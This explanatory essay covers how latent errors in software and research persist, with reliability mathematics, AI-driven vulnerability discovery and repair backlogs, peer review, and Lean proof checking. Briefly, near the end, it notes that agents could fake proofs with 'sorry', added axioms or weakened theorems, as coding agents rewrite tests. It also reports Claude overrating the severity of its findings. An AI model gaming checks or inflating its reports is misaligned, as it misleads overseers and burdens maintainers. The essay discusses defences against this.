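Perhaps it does little harm if some flaws stay hidden for decades. On this view, people notice the effects of any error that matters and repair it, so the errors that stay hidden must be harmless and nobody has to look for them. A program that gets every invoice wrong brings complaints within days, while one that will go wrong only in 2100 can stay as it is for now. Heavy use makes an error more harmful, but it also gives more people a chance to notice it.

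The evidence on fault lifetimes gives some support to the idea that consequential errors show up in use, because ordinary bugs seem to come to light sooner than vulnerabilities. Software reliability researchers have also expressed the idea mathematically, which shows how much of it is true.

### How use removes frequent failures

Suppose a fault causes a failure once in 1,000 hours of use on average, and someone repairs it the first time it does. The chance that it survives 1,000 hours is about 37 percent, and the chance that it survives 10,000 hours is about 1 in 22,000. In general, a fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). It can cause trouble afterwards only if it has survived, so its expected failure rate after *t* hours is

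λ × e^(−λ*t*)

If λ is large, the fault would cause many failures, but it has almost certainly gone. If λ is tiny, the fault is probably still there but hardly ever does anything. The product is greatest in between, at λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), with e about 2.718. No fault can have a higher expected failure rate than that after *t* hours, however often it caused failures at the start. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, added up this limit for a program with *N* faults:

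Expected failure rate after *t* hours ≤ *N*/(e*t*)

After running for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, a program that started with 1,000 faults will fail at most 0.037 times an hour, or about once every 27 hours. The table shows the case where all 1,000 faults cause failures at the same rate.

| Each fault causes a failure once in | Program fails at first once in | Faults left after 10,000 hours | Program then fails once in |
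|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 hour | Probably none | 22,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 368 | 27 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 100 hours | 905 | 111 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 990 | 1,010 hours |

The program that was worst at the start ends up the most reliable. In the last row, more than a year of use removes only ten faults and makes almost no difference.

Real faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) accounts for this with a distribution that fits data from IBM and Stratus operating systems. With a spread of failure rates typical of those systems, the worst case for the same program improves to about one failure in 75 hours.

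*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) lists several assumptions that the limit depends on. People must keep using the program in the same way. Each fault must cause its own failures, and removing one fault must not affect the others. Someone must detect every failure and correct the fault at once.

The last assumption matters most for latent errors. If a fault causes *d* failures on average before anyone corrects it, the limit rises to *Nd*/(e*t*). The security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. With a *d* of 8, the program with 1,000 faults could still fail as often as every 3.4 hours after 10,000 hours of use. If nobody recognises the failures, there is no limit. The hospital's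 liver-damage routine gives a wrong rate every month, but these failures don't lead to a repair because nobody recognises them.

The mathematics therefore supports only the claim that use removes faults that often cause failures people recognise. Many rare faults remain, and frequent ones may also remain if their failures look normal.

### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

The best-known data on rare faults come from Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Customers could find such faults within a few years because they ran so many machines. If 10,000 machines run a program day and night, a 5,000-year fault causes a failure about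 every six months.

Adams's data also support the optimistic claim. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures, and people tended to find those faults early. He concluded that a typical customer should install the fixes for these faults. Once the code had seen some hundreds of months of use, he thought the customer should repair most other faults only after they caused a problem. Every fix can introduce a new fault, and after many fixes, the next fix may be as likely to do harm as good.

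That is sensible advice for a business computer, but a fault's failure rate doesn't measure how bad each failure is. If a million cars were each driven for an hour a day, and their braking software had a fault that caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running time, the brakes would fail about eight times a year across all the cars.

A rare failure can also be enormous. On 15 January 1990, millions of people who tried to make long-distance calls on AT&T's American network heard only that all circuits were busy. *Balancing static and dynamic testing* (Hatton, 2000) traces the nine-hour outage, which reportedly caused a loss of $1.1 billion, to one misplaced line of code among 3 million. The line was in error-recovery code, which runs only after something else has gone wrong. Until that day, the telephone switches had reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out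 of service a year, and the error revealed itself only by causing the outage.

The number of faults already found doesn't show how many remain. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation. The testers may have examined those modules thoroughly and barely looked at the others, but the study had no data on testing effort.

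### How much testing can establish

If waiting for rare failures is too dangerous, people can test the work before relying on it. If a program fails on a share *p* of its inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 3,000 passed tests support at most a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses.

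Some systems need far lower failure rates. The usual requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

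Nobody can show by testing alone that software meets this standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers with one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. Testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone with no prior opinion about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The program would have to run for a billion hours without failing before that person should give even odds that it will last another billion.

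Fixing bugs during testing helps, but each fix tends to help less than the one before. In one program that Butler and Finelli describe, removing the first few bugs cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to 0.26 percent. Removing three more cut it only to 0.08 percent. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

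Faster computers shift the limit. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test. The liver-damage routine is such a program, but 16 days of running it on last year's records would give about 14 million correct answers, because the error affects only patients still in hospital and all of last year's have been discharged. Someone also has to know the right answer to every test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after 20 years and wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results now mattered more. They also denied having set a single limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

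Evidence other than testing can help a great deal, especially for small programs. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a program contains a dangerous fault, the chance that it never fails dangerously is at least 90 percent, however long people use it. By contrast, someone whose only evidence is a test without failures should give the program about a 1 percent chance of running without failure for 100 times as long as the test. But the one-in-ten figure needs its own evidence, and a record of careful development is rarely enough to justify it.

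### Attackers look for rare conditions

The calculations so far assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker causes them on purpose. Customers rarely enter database commands in a name field, so a SQL injection flaw might never be triggered by accident, but an attacker can trigger it on the first visit. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, notes that a reliability result holds only for a particular pattern of use. An attacker changes that pattern, so years of trouble-free operation are weak evidence of how the software will behave under attack.

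Anderson asked whether publishing a program's code helps attackers or defenders more. He showed that in a large system the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. If keeping the code secret makes every bug ten times as hard to find, an attacker needs ten times as long to find any particular bug. But the company's testers were slowed just as much and left many easier bugs in place, so the attacker finds one of those about as quickly as before. The two effects cancel, and secrecy helps neither side. Anderson presented this as an ideal case and expected any real advantage to come from departures from it, such as companies being slow to fix known bugs.

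Attackers have an advantage when there are many rare bugs. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the example of a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing, so he can expect to find one bug in his first year. Brian, who defends the computer, has 10 million hours of testing a year and finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 1 percent. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which do not follow from his assumptions.)

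Like Rescorla's argument, this result assumes that different people find different bugs, which AI has made less true. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, says that duplicate reports of bugs from different people now arrive daily, which "never happened before" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). The kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers using AI tools often find the same bug on the same day. If Paddy and Brian use similar models, Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug is much higher than 1 percent. He would still be at a disadvantage with bugs that only Paddy's tools can find.

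Brian also has options other than finding every bug. Anderson mentions that a single change, such as a better compiler, may remove a whole class of bugs, and that the critical part of a system may be small enough to check thoroughly. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it is worth, even if bugs remain.

The claim that consequential errors reveal themselves in use is weak for security flaws, because an attack can succeed without causing a visible failure. If Paddy copies the army's list of informers, the original stays where it was and the computer works as usual.

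### Harm that people do not trace to the error

Even without an attacker, serious harm can be hard to recognise if it is spread thinly. In July 1999 General Motors had to recall 3.5 million vehicles because a software defect had lengthened their stopping distances by 15 to 20 metres. Hatton reports that federal investigators had received almost 11,000 complaints and reports of 2,111 crashes, with 293 injuries. That is fewer than one reported crash for every 1,600 vehicles. A driver who ran into the car in front could easily have blamed her own late braking, and only someone who collected reports from many drivers could see the pattern.

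An error that takes a long time to cause visible harm can spread widely first. Suppose engineers use a program that underestimates how fast steel corrodes, and they build 50 bridges a year with it. If the first bridge shows dangerous damage after 30 years, 1,500 bridges have the same weakness by then. Using the program more heavily would not expose the error earlier, because building more bridges a year would not make the first one corrode any sooner.

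Sometimes people see the wrong result but have nothing to compare it with, as with the hospital's rate of 1 in 500. A second program could supply the comparison, but it may make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so even programmers who never speak to each other go wrong in the same places.

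The error may also be in the measure people would use to notice trouble. The vaccine refrigerator's temperature chart, for example, relied on the same program that had lost the readings, and neuroscientists used AFNI's program to tell brain activity from noise. An error in a measure can hide many other errors, and consulting the measure more often only makes people more confident. Tests of whether an AI system is safe have the same weakness, and nobody can safely check them by waiting for a disaster.

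Finally, the people who notice a failure may be unable to get it repaired. Anderson compared how countries handled disputes over cash withdrawals. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless until waves of fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. The European customers knew that money was missing, but their complaints gave the banks little reason to look for the cause.

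### Errors that come to light quickly

The claim that consequential errors reveal themselves in use holds best when a wrong result makes other people's work fail. If an update to a widely used library makes a function add up columns incorrectly, programs that depend on it may fail their tests the same day. A payroll program that underpays everyone by a tenth affects hundreds of people who know their salary, check their pay every month and have reason to complain. A chemist who follows a published recipe and gets no product also learns that something is wrong, though perhaps not what.

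Citing a result does not test it the way using it does. Papers have mentioned a "vegetative electron microscope", an instrument that does not exist, as anyone who had tried to use one would have discovered. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error likewise went unnoticed through years of citation until someone redid the calculation.

AI could make this kind of use more common. An agent can rerun a published analysis or try out a new function with little effort, so more results could be tested in use soon after they appear. This would help most where a wrong result makes the next step fail visibly. If an agent used the hospital's rate in a treatment guideline, nothing would fail, and the error would go unnoticed.

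### A test for a given error

Whether a failure leads to a correction depends on who sees the result, what they can compare it with, and whether they can get the error fixed. If the estimated chance of correction is 1 in 20 per failure, about 20 failures will happen on average before someone corrects the error. This average is the *d* in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula. Multiplying it by the harm per failure gives the expected harm before correction.

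In the table, the chances for the payroll program and the hospital routine are invented.

| Error | Chance that one failure leads to a correction | Average failures before correction | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program underpays everyone | 1 in 2 | 2 | Two months of missing pay, which the employer can refund |
| Hospital routine reports too low a rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 years of monthly reports that mislead doctors |
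| Misplaced line in telephone software | Almost certain | 1 | A nine-hour outage |

The last row shows why a high chance of correction is not always enough. If even one failure would be unacceptable, people have to find the error before it causes one. When harm is delayed, the count must include everything that goes wrong before the first effect is visible, such as all 1,500 bridges. If someone could gain by triggering the error, it is safer to assume that they will than to rely on how rarely it happens by accident.

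People can measure how likely readers are to notice an error instead of guessing. The hospital group could put a wrong rate of 1 in 500 into a draft report, show it separately to 30 doctors who normally read such reports, and tell them the truth afterwards. If none of them questions the figure, then by the 3/*n* rule, probably fewer than one in ten such readers would. The group should then arrange a second count of the patients, because it can't rely on readers to notice the error.

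## Whether finding and fixing errors keeps pace with output

Recounting the hospital's patients would expose the wrong rate, but someone has to do the recount, and AI systems produce more work to check every month. Latent errors accumulate if new work adds them faster than people and tools remove them.

### A model of the stock of errors

Let *B* be the number of undetected errors in work that people rely on, and *G* the amount of new work per month. If *a* is the number of errors per unit of work that get past the first checks, new latent errors arrive at a rate of *aG*. If people find and fix a share *r* of the stock each month, the stock changes at the rate

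d*B*/d*t* = *aG* − *rB*

When output is constant, *B* settles at *aG*/*r*, where the errors removed balance those added. When output grows at a steady rate *g*, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Then d*B*/d*t* equals *gB*, and solving for *B* gives

*B* = *aG*/(*g* + *r*)

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a month, and one in ten contains an error that passes the first checks. That adds 100 latent errors a month. If output grows by 5 percent a month (*g*) and the company finds and fixes 10 percent of its latent errors each month (*r*), it has 100/0.15, or about 667, latent errors, and that number doubles every 14 months, as output does. The share of all the errors ever made that are still undetected stays at *g*/(*g* + *r*), or one third.

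Now suppose the company has a fixed number of reviewers, who can find and fix at most 67 errors a month. At first this limit makes no difference, because 67 is 10 percent of 667.

| Month | New errors per month | Undetected, if 10% are fixed each month | Undetected, if 67 are fixed each month | Undetected share of all errors ever made, with 67 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 667 | 667 | 33% |
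| 12 | 182 | 1,215 | 1,511 | 41% |
| 24 | 332 | 2,213 | 3,707 | 56% |
| 36 | 605 | 4,033 | 8,366 | 69% |

After three years the reviewers work as hard as ever but remove less than 1 percent of the stock each month, and the undetected share keeps rising towards 100 percent. A single increase in staff only delays this. Even in the company that fixes a constant share, doubling *r* to 20 percent would cut the stock from 667 to 400, but ten months of growth would bring it back. To hold *r* steady, the number of repairs has to grow as fast as output.

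Output is currently growing much faster than 5 percent a month. Agents' pull requests on GitHub rose about sixfold between March and September 2026, a continuous growth rate of about 30 percent a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured an average vulnerability lifetime of four years, which implies an *r* of about 2 percent a month. At those rates, about 93 percent of the errors ever made would still be undetected. Neither rate will last, since output cannot keep growing sixfold every six months and the lifetimes were measured before AI could search code well. But even if better tools raised *r* to 30 percent a month, half of the errors would be undetected as long as output kept growing this fast.

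Some errors are harder to find than others, but the model does not account for this. Suppose that 80 of the company's 100 new errors are easy to find and 20 are hard, and that each month the company finds half of the easy errors in the stock and 1 percent of the hard ones. The stock then contains about 145 easy errors and 333 hard ones. A tool that doubles the detection rate only for easy errors reduces the total by only 14 percent.

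### What a surge of discoveries means

People are finding more security flaws. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the organisations that number vulnerabilities recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives two counts, 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the site CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

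In the model, the number of errors found each month is *r* times *B*, so the total alone doesn't show why it rose. Discoveries can double because searchers have become twice as good, because there are twice as many errors, or through some mixture of the two. If searchers have improved, the stock of errors is being run down faster than before. If there are more errors to find, software is getting worse and the extra discoveries are a result of that.

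The age of a flaw helps show whether its discovery reflects better searching or newly added errors. The PHP and EDK II flaws existed long before AI wrote any code, so their discovery in 2026 reflects better searching. A flaw in code that an agent wrote last month is a new error. A breakdown of the 100,000 vulnerabilities by age would be the most useful single piece of evidence on this question, but nobody has published one. Reporting habits also affect the count. Google's threat researchers found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

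The overlap between searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws a program has, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, a second team finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it also found a fifth of all the flaws, the program has about 400, of which the two teams have found 160. If 60 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be only about 133. The method assumes that the teams search independently. Teams that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Linux developers now receive duplicate reports every day, which could mean that few flaws are left or that everyone is searching with the same tools.

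### Finding, confirming, fixing and installing

Finding a flaw makes software safer only once someone has confirmed it, maintainers have released a fix and users have installed the fix. The best public record of finding, confirming and fixing flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes the results, which exclude fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

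The table gives the totals that Anthropic published for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms have reviewed about one candidate in six. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says nobody has yet had time to report many of the confirmed bugs to maintainers. To get around the queue, it has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without the independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the reported bugs.

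Critics cite a lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He counted 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 more that maintainers had received, 193 waiting to be reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and November the number of findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

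KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found both correct. Maintainers have since released repairs for 629 of the reported flaws, but the ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed". The larger figure is the better measure of repair. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its analysis with an advertisement for its products.

Garrity also sees the jump from 2 duplicates to more than 1,600 as confirming his earlier warning that the longer findings waited, the more likely it was that someone else would find and fix them first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show how much sorting a large search creates, and are little evidence of whether other people found the bugs first.

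By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97. Over the next five and a half months, Anthropic reported another 3,491 and maintainers repaired another 532, which is between six and seven new reports for every repair. The backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At roughly 100 repairs a month, clearing it would take almost four years even with no new reports.

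That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Some of the reports are false alarms that need no repair. More than half of the reports seem to have reached maintainers after the September snapshot that Garrity (2026) describes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so they were at most about two months old. Anthropic's policy normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. The share repaired has also risen from 6 to 12 percent. Still, the figures resemble the model's second case more than its first, because repairs have increased far more slowly than discoveries.

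As Rescorla warned, publishing a flaw also helps attackers, and so does releasing the repair, because they can compare the old and new versions. According to KIberblick, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If people find errors faster but don't repair them faster, more errors will be known but unrepaired. Users can at least protect themselves against known errors, but attackers can also exploit them more easily.

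### Maintainers' workload

Many widely used open-source projects depend on a few people, some of them unpaid. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each, though some projects received dozens. Anthropic is also only one of many senders. VulnCheck could link 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the total. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reports that researchers now send private reports to maintainers through GitHub at record scale.

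People disagree about the quality of these reports, partly because it has changed so fast. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. It also says that models found less than 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026.

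Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, has had a more mixed experience. In May he spent hours on five findings that Anthropic had described as confirmed, and only one turned out to be a vulnerability, of low severity. In the autumn he received 45 more reports. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were low-severity vulnerabilities and 9 were still awaiting a decision, so at most 15 (44 percent) could turn out to be vulnerabilities.

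This differs greatly from the 94.2 percent of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real, but the two figures measure different things. The later curl reports came from Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), a service that sends reports without human review to maintainers who sign up for it. The firms also count a bug as real even when the maintainers already know about it or see no reason to fix it. Many people have spent years searching curl for flaws, so the easy ones are probably gone. A project that few people have examined might get a much higher share of useful reports.

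Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder to decide which errors to fix first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings could put off only 8.5 percent of the findings.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design repairs, according to longform.social. Curl changed its procedure instead. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them, and has kept its private channel for serious flaws. More than 90 percent of the reports it received in recent years were about less serious flaws. Attackers can read the public reports too, but curl accepts this small risk to have more time for dangerous flaws.

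### Repairs that never reach users

Developers usually work on a software project's main branch, while users install released versions. A fix made on the main branch protects users only after someone copies it into a release. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes searching public projects for security fixes that were never copied (Bressers 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). He says the search returned thousands of results, including serious vulnerabilities in popular projects.

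The maintainers in these cases generally knew they were repairing a security flaw, and often mentioned the official advisory in the commit. But they have to copy the repair to older versions by hand, because only they know which ones they still support. Some projects had set up a label to start the copying automatically, but it didn't work or they never used it. The commit is public, so an attacker can read a description of a flaw that is still present in the version people use. Statistics that cover only the main branch would also count such a flaw as repaired. Nisimi has not shown that all of his results are exploitable, and his employer sells security products, but the cause he describes is ordinary, and more reports would make it worse.

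Users then have to install the release. Organisations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, according to Moody's (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026). America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now requires federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days. But *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration that suggest the rush to patch is breaking things. It also reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos, but few hospitals or small companies could do the same.

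Most flaws never hurt anyone. VulnCheck finds that about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities are exploited, a share that has stayed steady as the total has grown. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for those found by AI. The backlog would matter much less if people could predict which flaws will be exploited. CISA's directive uses four questions to try to identify them, including whether the affected system is reachable from the internet and whether an attack can be fully automated. But the number of exploited flaws still grows with the total, and attackers with better models may be able to exploit some of the flaws that have not yet been exploited.

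### Submissions and reviewers in science

Science already had too little checking before AI. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson et al., 2024) reports that the two main journal indexes listed about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists grew little if at all. Each scientist therefore had more papers to write, edit and review.

Machine learning has had the steepest recent growth. The conference ICLR received about 7,300 submissions for 2024, about 11,600 for 2025 and 19,490 for 2026. It still collected roughly four reviews per paper, because it requires authors to review other people's submissions. In the model, this rule makes the number of reviewers increase with output, which removes the cap on repairs. It does not guarantee good reviews, since many of the new reviewers have little experience and all of them have their own papers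 to finish.

Some reviewers hand the work to AI. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram, which makes the AI detector that Wiki Education uses, had screened all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and judged 21 percent of them to be entirely AI-written. It is unclear whether this lowers *r*. AI tools find many planted errors in papers, and a careful AI review may be better than a careless human one. But an editor who believes that four people have read a paper may have one person's opinion and three similar answers from similar models. This makes undisclosed AI reviews worse than disclosed ones, even when the text is the same.

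AI can also help reviewers without replacing them. In an experiment at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues used AI to give feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague comments and apparent misunderstandings. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The experiment measured the quality of the reviews, not how many errors they caught, so it is only indirect evidence about *r*.

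Peer review is a small part of how science corrects itself. Testing by other people matters more, and the evidence suggests that the backlog of untested work is growing. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said that AI saves them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

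An untested hypothesis is not a latent error, because nobody relies on it yet. A longer backlog may even be a good sign, if scientists have more ideas worth testing and can choose the best. But experiments still take weeks of laboratory time, and the danger is that a scientist with forty untested hypotheses is less likely to spend those weeks repeating somebody else's published result. The survey had no question about whether scientists were repeating fewer published results.

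### Whether cheap AI checking can close the gap

Many people expect checking to fall behind. Alenezi's review of 23 studies concludes that verification has become the step that limits software development. The argument is that an agent can write code without taking up anyone's time, but confirming a fault requires somebody who knows what the code is for, and repairing it requires somebody with the authority to change it. There are few such people, and AI does not make more of them. Anthropic says that the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches. This is good evidence because the company has as much AI as anyone and an interest in saying that AI solves the problem. Bodkin and colleagues measured a decline in reviewers' comments per line of code, which suggests that checking is also falling behind inside AI companies.

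The opposite view is that checking can grow with output. Every new piece of AI-written work can come with an AI check, and if the check costs a tenth as much as the work, that ratio can hold even when there is a hundred times more work. In the model, *r* then need not fall. People have limited how many errors get repaired, but on this view that limit will rise as AI takes over confirming and repairing errors as well as finding them.

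Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July and more than 1,400 in October. It owns its code and pays its engineers, so it does not have to persuade volunteers to accept changes. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a company adding repair capacity to software it does not own. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick runs a similar but small search, and it checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, because KIberblick's project is tiny and maintainers may have had longer to deal with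 its reports, but it fits what maintainers say they want.

These successes show that the number of repairs can grow quickly when someone pays for them. They do not show that *r* has risen, because nobody knows how many flaws Microsoft's software contains. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that open-source projects need sustained investment, and the contrast between Microsoft and the volunteers supports this. Much of the current delay in repairing software comes from a lack of funding, which can be increased faster than the supply of experts.

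The optimistic view is weaker for errors that are hard to confirm. When an AI system reports that a certain input lets an attacker crash a program, another program can test that input. This step needs no human judgement, so it can grow with output. Machine-checked proof offers something similar where people can state exactly what a program should do. But if an AI reviewer reports that the hospital's routine should include patients without a discharge date, confirming it takes someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records and what the doctors meant by a rate. Most of the evidence that checking is easy comes from errors that a program can confirm, and there are no comparable figures for errors that need human judgement.

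AI checking may do the most good before anyone relies on the work, when it reduces *a* instead of raising *r*. Halving *a* eventually halves the stock of errors at any rate of growth. If an agent catches an error in its own draft, nobody has to report it, publish an advisory, copy a fix into older releases or get thousands of users to install it. Such checks don't remove existing errors, though, and those remain with the maintainers who are now receiving the reports.

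## Machine-checked proof as a way to check work at scale

An AI reviewer can miss a fault, and a second reviewer may miss it too. A proof checker is a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. It applies the same rules to every author, including an AI agent that cheats on tests.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The argument has to spell out steps that a person would skip:

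1. The first number equals 2 × *a* for some whole number *a*, by the definition of "even".
2. The second number equals 2 × *b*, for the same reason.
3. The sum therefore equals 2 × *a* + 2 × *b*.
4. This equals 2 × (*a* + *b*), by a rule that Lean's library has already proved.
5. The sum is therefore twice a whole number, which is the definition of "even".

A part of Lean called the kernel checks each step. If step 4 had 2 × (*a* × *b*) instead, the kernel would reject the proof. A reader has to trust the kernel and three standard axioms, the assumptions that Lean's mathematics rests on. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and people have written other kernels that check the same proofs. A model can even find a proof by guessing, because the kernel rejects wrong guesses.

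Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs because they took so long to write. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof confirmed the result in November 2026.

AI now does much of the work of formalising proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November its agents could do it in 30 hours.

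### What people still have to read

Checking a longer proof takes more computer time, but people have to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not those 13 million lines. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that they have to judge whether the formal theorem means the same thing as the original conjecture. Proof checking can therefore keep up with growing output better than a fixed team of reviewers.

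Someone also has to check that the author has not cheated. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step so that they can work on the rest of the proof. It also lets them add their own axioms. An agent could use either to fake a finished proof, or change the theorem to an easier one, much as coding agents rewrite tests. A tool called Comparator can catch all three tricks. It takes the theorem from a separate file and checks that the proof establishes exactly that theorem using only the three standard axioms.

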